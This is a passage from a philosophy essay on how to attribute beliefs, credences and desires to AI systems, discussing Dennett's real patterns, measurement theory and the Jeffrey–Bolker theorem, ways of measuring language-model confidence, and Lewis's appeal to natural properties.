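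McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross allow only one real pattern in each set of data and give no reason for this limit. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in measurements of sea level, and it would be odd to say that only one of them was real. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge at the equator, uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides, currents and winds produce smaller differences.

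McAllister goes on to argue that every pattern is real. We can split any data into any series we like plus a remainder, and he thinks something in the world must have caused each part. An interpretationist, however, has to exclude some patterns. A random series of yeses and noes, plus a list of corrections, would reproduce a language model's answers perfectly, but nobody should attribute to the model the beliefs that the random series would express. McAllister objects that any limit on noise used to exclude such patterns is arbitrary. But we don't choose the point at which an interpretation stops being shorter than a bare list of the answers, at least once we have settled on a language to write it in. Dennett can use that point to exclude worthless interpretations, though it doesn't help him rank the good ones.

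Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves, and proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret a system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This test would exclude the elaborate maps with which Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to untrained networks, because those maps did most of the computation. It would not decide between A and B, whose accounts are about equally easy to apply to the detector.

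John Haugeland raised a different problem in his essay *Pattern and Being*. Dennett describes a pattern both as something that shortens a description and as something an observer could recognize. Haugeland asked what makes it possible for the observer to be wrong. In later work, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* discusses, he uses chess to explain how. Players need everyday skills, such as telling a diagonal from a straight line. They also need a "resilient ability" to tell whether what happens on the board obeys the rules. If a bishop seems to have left its diagonal, they can't ignore it, because either someone has misjudged the move or broken the rules, or the game isn't chess.

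For beliefs, the corresponding rules would be standards of rationality. Interpreters who dismiss every failed prediction as noise are like players who ignore illegal moves, so A and B should each say in advance what would make them give up their account. This would prevent a lot of careless interpretation, but people can apply different standards with equal discipline. In Curry's example, the priest can judge the parishioner's belief strictly by thoughtful participation in the Church, and the deacon can judge it just as strictly by what the parishioner sincerely says.

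### Accepting more than one pattern

Frankish accepts that interpreters with different interests may use different conceptions of belief, but he doesn't think this threatens objectivity. Each conception may pick out a slightly different real pattern, and these patterns may be compatible. On this pluralist view, the interpreters all describe real patterns and are mistaken only if they claim that theirs is the only one.

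Frankish interprets chatbots this way. He thinks a chatbot wants only to play a "chat game", in which it produces replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. Someone else might interpret it as trying to predict the next word. Frankish allows that this interpretation could also pick out a real pattern, but interpreters would have to attribute so many detailed beliefs about sequences of words that it would hardly help them predict the replies. He also considers whether the chatbot has beliefs about Balzac or only about which sentences make good moves in the game. He suspects that both interpretations would predict the same replies and so differ only in notation.

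Pluralism works well for Jones and Brown's bets on dots, because both can say that their pattern is there and helps them win. It also works for the sea, where the effects of rotation, gravity and wind add up to a single height at each place. But A's credence of 0.43 and B's credence of 0.75 are not parts of a single total. B says that the detector considers the payment probably fraudulent, and A denies it, even if neither claims to have found the only pattern. A pluralist who wants both to be right must either make belief relative to a pattern or show that their accounts only seem to conflict and are two notations for the same facts, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

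## Belief attribution compared with measurement

A thermometer in Detroit may read 32 while one across the river in Canada reads 0. The readings differ because the first thermometer uses Fahrenheit and the second Celsius, not because temperature is relative to the observer. If rival interpretations of an AI system differed only in this way, both could be correct and belief would not depend on the interpreter. To tell whether they do, we need to know what makes two sets of numbers measurements of the same thing.

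### How numbers represent things

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most philosophers agree that to measure something is to interact with it in order to represent part of it in abstract terms, such as numbers. Representational theories of measurement explain when such a representation is correct. They start with an empirical structure, which consists of objects and the relations we can observe among them without using numbers. For example, we can lay two wooden rods side by side to see which is longer, or join them end to end. We then look for a mapping that gives each rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and two joined rods get the sum of their separate numbers.

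A representation theorem proves that such a mapping exists, provided that the objects meet certain conditions. Balzer (1992), in *The Structuralist View of Measurement*, notes that we can often test these conditions directly. A uniqueness theorem then shows how much two correct mappings can differ. For rods, they can differ only by a positive multiplier, such as the 39.37 that converts metres into inches. For everyday temperature scales, we can also move the zero:

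°F = 1.8 × °C + 32.

These conversions are admissible transformations, because they preserve everything the numbers represent. Only what stays the same under all of them is a fact about the rods or the air. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives the example of saying that one day was some number of times as warm as another. If it was 10°C yesterday and is 20°C today, today seems twice as warm, but in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 50 and 68. Ratios of temperature differences do stay the same. A rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice as big as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

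Suppes warns in *Measurement Theory and Engineering* that we can always prove a trivial representation theorem by letting the things we want to represent stand for themselves. A theorem is only as interesting as the structures we use for the representation. The same warning applies to interpreters who can encode any behaviour as a set of beliefs.

### Sentences in place of numbers

Davidson thought that we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's beliefs, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. Curry reports that Davidson followed Quine in contrasting full indeterminacy with a weak kind, like the choice of whether to call the freezing point of water 32°F or 0°C. Whether it is below freezing has the same correct answer on either scale. Davidson held that there is likewise a correct answer to whether someone has a certain attitude, whichever scheme the interpreter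 uses.

His example about Rome fits this comparison well. We can convert the ordinary interpretation into its rival by moving everything 100 miles south, and the speaker will say and do the same things under either interpretation.

Robert Matthews developed the comparison into a general account of propositional attitudes, such as belief, in his 2007 book *The Measure of Mind*. When we say that a stone weighs five kilograms, we relate it to the number five, but the number isn't inside the stone. Matthews argues that when we say that someone believes that it is raining, we similarly relate them to a proposition to pick out their psychological state. We can't infer that their head contains a sentence-like representation with the same structure. If this is right, an interpreter can correctly attribute a belief to a language model without first finding a matching proposition in its activations.

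The comparison with measurement tells us which disagreements are harmless only if we know which transformations are admissible. For ordinary beliefs, philosophers have not agreed on which relations an attribution must preserve, so they have no accepted uniqueness theorem. Decision theorists have such a theorem for credence and desire. Chalmers observes that desire, unlike credence, has no obvious absolute scale, so one might expect the theorem to leave some freedom in how we measure desires and none in how we measure credences.

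### The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent has preferences among propositions. To prefer one proposition to another is, roughly, to prefer learning that it is true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

*D*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*Xᵢ* | *X*) × *D*(*Xᵢ*).

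Here *P* is credence, *D* is desirability, and the *Xᵢ* are mutually exclusive ways for *X* to be true.

Ethan Bolker found conditions on preferences that guarantee that some pair of *P* and *D* represents them. The preferences must be complete, consistent and continuous, and must meet two further conditions, which Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, calls averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "*X* or *Y*" to rank between *X* and *Y* when the two can't both be true. We can test whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally likely by joining each by "or" to a third proposition that is better or worse, and seeing whether the agent is indifferent between the results. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we choose. Bolker's theorem also assumes that we can always divide a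 proposition further, for instance by whether some coin lands heads.

Bolker's uniqueness theorem then says how far two representations of the same preferences can differ. If we set the desirability of a necessary truth at 0, the allowed changes are

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (1 + *cD*(*X*))

*D*′(*X*) = *aD*(*X*) ÷ (1 + *cD*(*X*)),

where *a* is positive and 1 + *cD*(*X*) is positive for every *X* that the agent considers possible. The number *a* only stretches the scale of desirability. The number *c* changes the credences too, so the theorem leaves more freedom than one might expect.

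Suppose an AI system manages a farm's irrigation and would like rain. Ines assigns it a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow and desirabilities of +1 for rain and −1 for no rain. Tom sets *a* to 1 and *c* to ½, so he assigns it a credence of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 in rain and desirabilities of 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3 for rain and −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2 for no rain. The table also splits rain and no rain into windy and not windy.

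| Proposition | Credence (Ines) | Desirability (Ines) | Credence (Tom) | Desirability (Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and calm | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4375 | 0.86 |
| Rain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rain and wind | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| Dry and calm | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Dry | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Dry and windy | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.0625 | −6 |

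Ines and Tom rank all seven propositions in the same order, and both say that the system is indifferent between hearing that it will be calm and hearing that there will be rain and wind. They must agree on this, because *D*′ always increases with *D*. The change from Ines's numbers to Tom's also multiplies the product of credence and desirability by *a* for every proposition, so Tom's numbers satisfy Jeffrey's equation whenever Ines's do.

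Tom's choice of *c* works only if every desirability on Ines's scale is above −2. If the system thought there was some chance of a flood with a desirability of −3, Tom would have to give the flood a negative probability. Suppose everything the system considers possible has a desirability from −1.5 to 1.5. Then *c* can be anything between −2/3 and 2/3, and the system's preferences fit any credence in rain between about 0.17 and 0.83. If the limits were −15 and 15, and rain still had a desirability of 1, the range of credences would shrink to about 0.47 to 0.53. If desirability had no upper or lower limit, *c* would have to be 0 and the preferences would fix a single credence.

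### What the preferences settle

Some facts about credence are the same on every such interpretation. A proposition with a desirability of 0 keeps its credence, because its multiplier is 1. If the system doesn't care how a fair coin lands, Ines and Tom will both attribute a credence of 0.5 in heads. They also agree on the ratio of the credences in any two equally desirable propositions. Both say that the system considers calm weather twice as likely as rain with wind.

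When two propositions differ in desirability, however, Ines and Tom may disagree about which one the system considers more likely. Ines says it considers calm rain and a dry wind equally likely, but Tom says it considers calm rain seven times as likely. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, uses "manifest confidence ranking" for the comparisons on which all the representations agree. Someone who knew all of an agent's preferences could work out this ranking, but it leaves many pairs of propositions uncompared.

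Joyce rejects the conclusion that there is no fact about the uncompared pairs, as there is none about "twice as warm". That conclusion would make what someone can believe depend on how strongly they want things. The irrigation system's credence in rain, for example, would become more definite if it cared more about floods and droughts. Joyce adds that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still consider some events unlikely. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) similarly treats the freedom in Jeffrey's theory as a problem about evidence, since observed behaviour doesn't determine which beliefs and desires to attribute.

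Joyce's remedy is to add evidence about comparative confidence. We could ask the system whether it considers rain more likely than heads. On Ines's interpretation, it should say they are equally likely, and on Tom's, it should say rain is more likely. If the system can make all such comparisons, and they meet conditions that the mathematician Villegas set out in 1964, exactly one probability function fits them. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions on an infinite set of propositions must be identical if they put every proposition in the same order. So if Ines and Tom disagree about a probability, they also disagree about some comparison.

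There are other ways to narrow the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes Richard Bradley's proof that preferences about conditionals, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", can fix the credences. Leonard Savage's older theory uses preferences between bets. An agent who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads presumably considers rain more likely. But this inference works only if the prize is worth the same whether or not it rains, which rules out prizes such as free water. Savage's theory also needs preferences about gambles that could never take place, such as one in which a coin toss determines the weather.

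### When is a disagreement only about scale?

Tom's numbers are a legitimate transformation of Ines's, but they may still describe a different system. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two views about what credences are. Constructivists think that preferences are basic and that credences only describe them, so on their view Ines and Tom say the same thing. Realists think that credences are psychologically real and help to cause preferences, so they need a stricter test of whether Ines and Tom say the same thing.

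The paper's test allows some very unfamiliar scales. Instead of recording a length of *x* metres as *x*, we could record it as 10 to the power *x*. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would then get the numbers 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply instead of adding to get 100,000 for the joined rods. A fixed rule still converts every length from one scale to the other. Likewise, one fixed rule must convert credences between interpretations, and another must convert desires. Ines's and Tom's credences fail this test. Ines gives calm rain and a dry wind the same credence, 0.25, while Tom gives them 0.4375 and 0.0625, and no fixed rule could convert 0.25 into both. A realist should therefore say that at most one of them is right about the system's credences.

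An interpretationist doesn't have to choose between these views, because an interpretation must fit all of a system's dispositions, including how it answers questions and revises its opinions, and not only its preferences. This suggests that two interpreters' disagreement is only apparent if a fixed rule translates each one's reports into the other's, and the translated reports predict every disposition that the originals predicted. Ines and Tom's disagreement is only apparent if the system has no dispositions beyond its preferences, but it is real if the system can also say whether rain is more likely than heads, because the answer would count against one of them.

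By this criterion, A and B don't really disagree about a fraud detector that can only flag payments, since multiplying the odds of fraud by four turns A's credence into B's, with a matching change in the costs. But the bank's customer would then get no answer to whether the detector considered a payment "probably" fraudulent, because the answer would depend on the scale, as it does when we ask whether today is twice as warm as yesterday.

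Curry objects to the comparison with temperature because many interpreters, unlike two thermometers, don't measure the same thing. The priest and the deacon, for instance, look for different patterns in the same dispositions. Suppose a second parishioner affirms the resurrection whenever anyone asks but takes no part in the life of the Church. The priest will probably say that this man doesn't believe in the resurrection, and the deacon will say that he does. A third parishioner both affirms it and takes part, so both clergymen call her a believer. If we know only that the priest counts someone as a believer, we can't work out what the deacon will say.

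This is a strong objection to Davidson's use of the comparison, because a shared set of facts doesn't guarantee a rule for translating one report into another. The priest and the deacon can still translate their reports into a more detailed description. Curry thinks that if they tried to describe this parishioner's particular attitude, they might agree that she is sceptical but reverent. They would then agree about her dispositions but still disagree about whether to call her a believer.

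### Measuring a language model's confidence

Researchers commonly estimate a language model's confidence by asking it for a number, by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or by looking at the probability it assigns to a token such as "True". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that these researchers literally mean that the model has a degree of confidence, or credence. Many of the researchers want models to be honest about their uncertainty, and they recognize that calibration is not enough for that. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, but it could achieve this by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. Even if models do have them,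 these three methods may not detect them.

Keeling and Street object to asking a model for its credence as a number because the model chooses the tokens of its answer by weighted random sampling. It might say 95% on one occasion and 80% on the next, so a single answer isn't a reliable guide to its credence. Asking many times reduces this problem, and they suggest that people's reports of their own confidence may vary in a similar way.

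Repeated sampling raises another problem, because the answers depend on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of the possible answers more equal. Suppose that a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and gives "Yes" a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1. The odds of "Yes" are then 3 to 1. At a temperature of *T*, they become 3 to the power 1/*T* to 1, so "Yes" has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 63% at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street conclude that researchers should use the temperature used in training, typically 1. But for answers like these, any known temperature will do, just as any known scale will do for a measurement, because we can convert each of the three figures into the others.

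Another setting, top-*p* sampling, distorts answer frequencies more. It limits the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a model will say "Yes" every time whether it gives that answer a probability of 75% or 99%, so no rule can recover the difference from its answers. Keeling and Street recommend a threshold of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer tracks a credence.

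When the answer is a single token and the settings are neutral, repeated sampling and token probability measure the same thing, because the frequencies approach the probabilities over many trials. They can differ when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose its reasoning leads to "Yes" in 60 runs out of 100 and to "No" in the other 40, and each run ends with the model giving its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Sampling then suggests a confidence of 60% in "Yes", while the final token probability suggests near certainty in whichever answer the model reached. The 99% describes the model after a particular piece of reasoning, so the two figures need not conflict, but neither can be converted into the other.

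A further problem with token probabilities is that they apply to words, not propositions. Keeling and Street consider several rules for deriving a credence in a proposition from them. Suppose we ask a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, "Sure" 0.04, "No" 0.06, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant tokens 0.08. If we count only "Yes", its credence is 0.70. If we add words that mean the same, it is 0.74. If we then ignore everything except affirmations and denials, it is 0.74 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.93. For another question, the model might give "Yes" 0.70 and "No" 0.30, and all three rules would yield 0.70. The two questions get the same credence under the first rule but different credences under the third, so results under one can't be converted into results under the other, as they could if the rules were different scales for one quantity.

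The last rule also leaves out "Probably", although that word expresses an opinion about the film. Keeling and Street point out that the model's output involves "two separate scales", the probability of a word and the degree of confidence the word expresses, and there is no obvious way to combine them. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that differences in wording matter less than this implies. Smolin and Wilder's equation is in effect a rule for converting between differently worded questions, and it worked quite well for the most capable models. However, Yamin and colleagues found that decisions carried some information missing from stated probabilities, though only a little for the strongest models. So for capable models and narrow questions, stated probabilities and decisions come close to measuring one quantity on different scales,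 but the conversion isn't exact.

Researchers could extend this test to all three methods by applying each to the same large set of questions. If the methods measure the same quantity, the results from any two of them should fit a single rising curve of a simple kind chosen beforehand, apart from random error, and that curve should still fit on new topics. Even a good fit would not be conclusive, because different quantities can rise together, as height and weight do. Two measures of confidence might do so only because both depend on how often a topic appears in the training data. A stronger test would check whether the measures also give the same predictions about when the model will hedge, look for more information or change its mind.

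If the measures differ, an engineer who relies on token probabilities and a user who relies on the model's statements may be in the same position as the priest and the deacon. Each could report a real quantity accurately, and they could agree about every number, but they would still need a reason to call one quantity rather than the other the model's degree of belief.

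## Naturalness as a tie-breaker between interpretations

Suppose a mining robot that has never left Norway collects copper. We could interpret it as wanting copper, or as wanting things that are either copper and north of the equator or tin and south of it. Both interpretations fit everything the robot has done, but nobody would choose the second. Lewis thought there was an objective reason to prefer the first, because pieces of copper resemble one another in a way that a mix of northern copper and southern tin doesn't, whatever an interpreter knows or cares about. If he was right, interpreters could all use the same standard to break ties, and we would have reason to doubt premise 2 of the relativism objection.

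### Natural properties

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) counts any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties, so shared properties alone can't explain why two electrons are more alike than an electron and a donkey. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties give things their causal powers. It is the job of physics to discover the perfectly natural ones, such as electric charge, and other properties are natural to some degree. Being green is more natural than being "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

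Lewis needs this distinction because behaviour leaves many interpretations open. He describes an interpretation by two functions. *C* gives the subject's initial credence in each possible world (a complete way things could be), and *V* gives the world's desirability to the subject. The interpretation fits if the subject maximizes expected desirability whatever evidence it receives. If the subject has the same evidence and does the same things in two worlds, we can swap both their credences and their desirabilities without changing any expected desirability, so the new interpretation fits just as well.

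A delivery robot that never looks back shows how this works:

| After the robot leaves, its parcels | Credence (sensible) | Desirability (sensible) | Credence (perverse) | Desirability (perverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay on the doorstep | 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| turn to dust | 0.01 | −10 | 0.99 | 10 |

Delivering a parcel has an expected desirability of 9.8 on both interpretations. On the perverse one, the robot wants the parcels to turn to dust and is almost certain that they will.

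Lewis excludes such interpretations by charity, which he now takes to include a presumption in favour of eligible contents, those that involve fairly natural properties. On his view, naturalness is part of what makes a property a candidate for the content of a thought, so the presumption isn't a guess about how minds work. He also holds that a property's naturalness doesn't depend on our interest in it.

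### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's function "quus" is a test case for any theory of content. It gives the same answers as "plus" for small numbers but gives 5 if either number is above some limit. Suppose a pupil has never worked with numbers above the limit. Everything the pupil has written fits both functions, and we can reinterpret any instruction in the pupil's head to mean quus. We can't always appeal to what the pupil would do with larger numbers, because, as Lewis points out, the pupil might put the homework aside and complain that it was too hard.

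Lewis replies that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, and computing quus is not. Quus is "worse by a disjunction", so plus is the default interpretation. Someone can still mean quus, for instance by explicitly deciding to tease philosophers with it. Quus then fits that person's words and plans much better than plus does, and the better fit outweighs its lower eligibility.

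Suppose a language model adds numbers of up to twenty digits perfectly but gets half of all longer sums wrong. We could say that it is trying to add and makes mistakes, or that it perfectly computes a function that differs from addition wherever its answers do. The second interpretation fits every answer, but its function is little more than a list of exceptions, so Lewis would choose addition. If the model answered 5 to every longer sum, quus would be a serious candidate. Between these extremes, interpreters could agree about which function was more natural and still disagree about how much bad fit to accept in order to choose it. Lewis says that fit and eligibility trade off, but he doesn't say how to weigh them against each other.

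Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, also notes that ranking single properties by naturalness isn't enough to rank whole interpretations. Imagine three interpretations of the words "rock", "tree" and "human". The first might assign more natural properties than the second to two of the words, the second might do the same against the third, and the third against the first. Comparing them word by word then gives no winner. Lewis can avoid this if a property's naturalness depends on the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, because we can then add up the lengths for each interpretation.

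The role of eligibility is clearer in the case of the fraud detector. Suppose one interpreter says the detector classifies payments as fraudulent, and another says it classifies them as "fraudulish". A payment is fraudulish if it is fraudulent and below £10 million, or legitimate and at least £10 million. If no test payment reaches £10 million, the two interpretations agree on every test. Researchers could still test the detector on a larger, invented payment. But the second interpreter could change the definition, so that a payment is fraudulish if it is fraudulent and this detector screens it, or legitimate and this detector doesn't screen it. No test can now separate the two interpretations, because the detector screens every payment we show it. Lewis's proposal is most convincing here, because the first interpretation is clearly better and it is hard to believe that we prefer it only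 out of habit.

### Weatherson and Schwarz on Lewis

Many philosophers have attributed to Lewis the simple theory that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held it. The passages that suggest it come from Lewis's replies to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that we can make almost any consistent theory true by reinterpreting its words. Schwarz thinks Lewis was repairing an opponent's account of meaning for the sake of argument. In Lewis's own account, the meanings of sentences depend on conventions, and conventions depend on what speakers believe and expect. Naturalness plays only a small part, in fixing the contents of those beliefs, and Schwarz thinks Lewis could have dropped it without much damage.

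His best example is Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She may want soup, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup is the way to get one. Naturalness doesn't help us choose, since mud is about as natural as mushroom soup. We reject the second interpretation because people don't have a basic desire for mud. Naturalness doesn't help with the delivery robot either, because a parcel turning to dust is not especially unnatural.

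Schwarz suggests that we could replace Lewis's general principle with specific assumptions, such as that people don't believe soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. This is reasonable for human beings because we share many such assumptions about them, but we have no comparable set for AI systems. For example, we can't simply assume that a robot doesn't want mud, since one trained to clear drains might well want it.

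Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, takes a position between Schwarz and the usual reading. He agrees with Schwarz that naturalness has no direct effect on what words mean, but he thinks it affects what is rational. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has good reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that all emeralds are grue, even though every emerald they have seen is both. A charitable interpreter therefore attributes the belief about green to them. The formula "use plus naturalness" is then a shortcut that usually gives the right answer.

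The shortcut can fail badly. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and inscrutability*, constructed interpretations on which ordinary English sentences are about a mathematical model, and the contents they assign may be natural enough for them to beat the ordinary interpretation. Weatherson replies that they can't make sense of what people do. If O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels walks to the fridge, we can explain the walk if O'Leary's sentence was about beer, but not if it was about mathematics.

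Weatherson also doubts that one kind of naturalness can fill every role Lewis gave it. We can rationally generalize about colours, though they matter little to the laws of physics. Someone who didn't know how much being an electron matters to physics might have no reason to expect the next electron to be like the last. Weatherson concludes that content depends on the properties it is rational to generalize about, which may not be the ones fundamental in physics. This better explains why we prefer green to grue, but it is less useful against relativism, because Weatherson allows that which properties are natural in this sense may depend on how human beings in fact generalize, and an AI system may generalize differently.

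### Williams on rationality

Like Weatherson, Williams explains naturalness in terms of rationality. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, summarizes a theory on which the correct interpretation of an agent's inner states is the one that makes the agent most rational. Rationality here includes both consistency and responding well to reasons. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the difference with Sally, who ducks when someone throws a rock at her. On a perverse interpretation, she believes that the rock is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that moving will magically bring it back. This interpretation makes her behaviour consistent with her goals, but it needlessly attributes irrational beliefs and a desire for pain to her.

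Williams also wants to rule out an interpretation on which an agent thinks the universe is empty beyond the small "bubble" it can perceive and affect. Such an interpretation can match everything the agent sees and does, but the agent has no good reason to believe that nothing exists outside the bubble. A language model with access only to text would have a particularly small bubble.

In this theory, natural properties matter because they can explain things. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, considers "twisted" interpretations of Sally's concepts, whose errors cancel out as in Davidson's example about Rome. On these interpretations, she generalizes about bizarre properties that explain nothing, so she is worse at responding to evidence. Dickie, a critic, asks about a world where a demon with a tennis racquet keeps knocking red balls upwards. Colour explains nothing there either. Williams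 answers that Sally is still reasoning well from misleading data when she concludes that red balls turn upwards. Similarly, a fraud detector could reasonably treat weekends as suspicious if most frauds in its training data happened at weekends, even if the pattern was a coincidence.

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers doubts that an interpretation has to make an agent this reasonable. We can easily imagine agents who have no morals and, with a little more effort, agents who don't learn from experience. He would rather fix the contents of perception first and derive the contents of thought from them. A concept of distance, for example, could get its content from seeing that things are one metre apart, and the thinker could then apply it to distances far outside the bubble. Chalmers adds that several interpretations often still fitted when earlier interpretationists restricted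 contents to natural properties.

A requirement of naturalness could also be arbitrary. In a 2015 interview on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams imagines people who say that a table's length is 2 and never mention a unit. What they say is useful and has a basis in fact, but it depends on an unstated choice of measuring stick. Perhaps our talk of belief depends on naturalness in a similar way, and another community could use a different restriction just as successfully. Williams thinks we can defend charity by asking why we attribute beliefs. One purpose is to find out whom we can persuade by giving reasons. That purpose suits someone arguing with a chatbot, but an auditor who wants to know how the chatbot will fail may not share it.

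### A and B have equally natural contents

Eligibility does not separate A from B, because they attribute different credences to the detector but in the same proposition, which is equally natural on both accounts. Both accounts also specify how bad the same two mistakes are. The same is true of Ines and Tom, who both attribute credences about rain to the irrigation system. Chalmers's proposal wouldn't help either, because A and B already agree about what the detector's inputs represent.

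On Williams's theory, A's account has an advantage if A is right about how bad a missed fraud is, because it makes the detector's desires more reasonable. But the starting credence that B attributes to the detector may be more reasonable, given the training data. To choose between the accounts, we would need to know how to weigh reasonable desires against reasonable beliefs. Williams assumes that there are facts about what is justified, and if these included a fact about the weighing, A or B would be wrong. Someone who doubts that there is such a fact still has two acceptable interpretations.

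### Simple in which language?

The simplicity of an account depends on the language in which we state it, which is a problem for an interpreter who hopes to choose the simpler one. Lewis gives an extreme example from the theory of scientific laws. We can state any theory, however complicated, as "Everything is *F*" if we let the predicate *F* apply to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. Lewis's remedy is to compare theories in a vocabulary whose basic predicates refer only to perfectly natural properties.

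The fraud case doesn't need anything so contrived. In ordinary numbers, B's account is simpler, because it has even odds and equal costs. But suppose the bank's staff describe everything relative to the bank's actual rate of fraud, which is one in five, and its official policy, on which a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false alarm. In their vocabulary, A's account is simpler, because it has the detector using the normal rate and the official costs. On B's account, the detector starts with four times the normal odds of fraud and gives missed frauds a quarter of their official weight.

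Computer scientists often measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes these lengths by no more than a fixed amount, however long the data are. That amount matters little when we compare theories of a huge body of data, but A's and B's accounts differ by only a few symbols, so the choice of language could easily change which one counts as simpler. Lewis's remedy doesn't help in practice, because nobody knows how to define a fraudulent payment in the vocabulary of physics.

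Even with an agreed language, simplicity can leave an agent's goals wide open. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by its policy π, which specifies what it does in every situation. An interpretation has two parts: a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how well or badly it pursues what it wants. The interpretation fits if

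*p*(*R*) = π.

Three absurd interpretations always fit an agent's behavior. On the first, the agent is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever it does in each situation. On the second, it wants the opposite and is perfectly anti-rational, so it always does what it wants least. On the third, it wants nothing and follows its policy π anyway.

These interpretations are also about as simple as any interpretation can be. For any pair that fits, running *p* on *R* produces π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π itself. The absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π, because we can build each of them from π with a short, fixed set of instructions. A sensible interpretation, with realistic goals and particular biases, will probably be more complex. And for any sensible interpretation, we can reverse both the goals and the planner to get another that fits and has almost the same complexity.

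Eligibility helps with some of these cases. "Whatever I in fact do in each situation" is a highly gerrymandered goal, so Lewis can reject it. But suppose someone says that the fraud detector wants frauds to succeed and is very bad at achieving this. The content of that goal is as natural as that of the ordinary one, so to exclude it we have to assume that the detector is fairly good at pursuing its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't establish them. Their remedy is much like Lewis's charity, and two interpreters who add different assumptions can infer different goals from the same policy. Choosing a language in which sensible interpretations are short would be another way of adding the assumptions.

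### Natural for whom?

Most serious disputes about AI systems don't involve gruesome properties like fraudulish. Suppose the bank labelled its training data by customers' complaints. One interpreter might then say that the detector represents payments as fraudulent, and another that it represents them as likely to lead to a complaint. Neither property is gruesome. Frauds that customers don't notice might provide a test, because they are unlikely to lead to complaints. But if the detector flagged only some of them, we would need to know which property was more natural, and by whose standard.

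For Lewis, a property is more natural the more simply it can be defined in terms of physics. That would make naturalness the same for every interpreter, but Williams says he has no idea how to define even shoes or string in terms of microphysics. He considers treating the properties of biology and other sciences as perfectly natural too, but fraud and complaints would still need long definitions. He also considers taking comparisons of naturalness as basic. We could then say that fraud is more natural than fraudulish without defining either, but two people who disagreed about whether fraud is more natural than complaints would have no method for settling it.

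Another option is to measure a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in a human language, such as English. "Fraudulent" is a single word, so fraud would count as very natural. But Williams asks why we should choose English over French or Mandarin. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to a slightly bluer range of colours than English speakers call "green". A standard based on English would bias the interpretation of "vert" towards green, which is plainly wrong. He also imagines creatures in an alien environment whose most important features we have no words for. The creatures could surely think about those features, and an AI system trained on protein structures or radio signals could be in a similar position.

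This suggests using the system's own categories. According to Pautz, Williams later took a step in this direction in his account of language, measuring the simplicity of a theory of what someone's words mean by its length in that person's language of thought. Pautz asks what we should say about a speaker who has no language of thought. The same question arises for neural networks. Researchers can list a network's features, but Paulo and Belrose found that the list can change with the random seed of the tool that produces it. We would also need to interpret an inner vocabulary before we could use it to compare contents.

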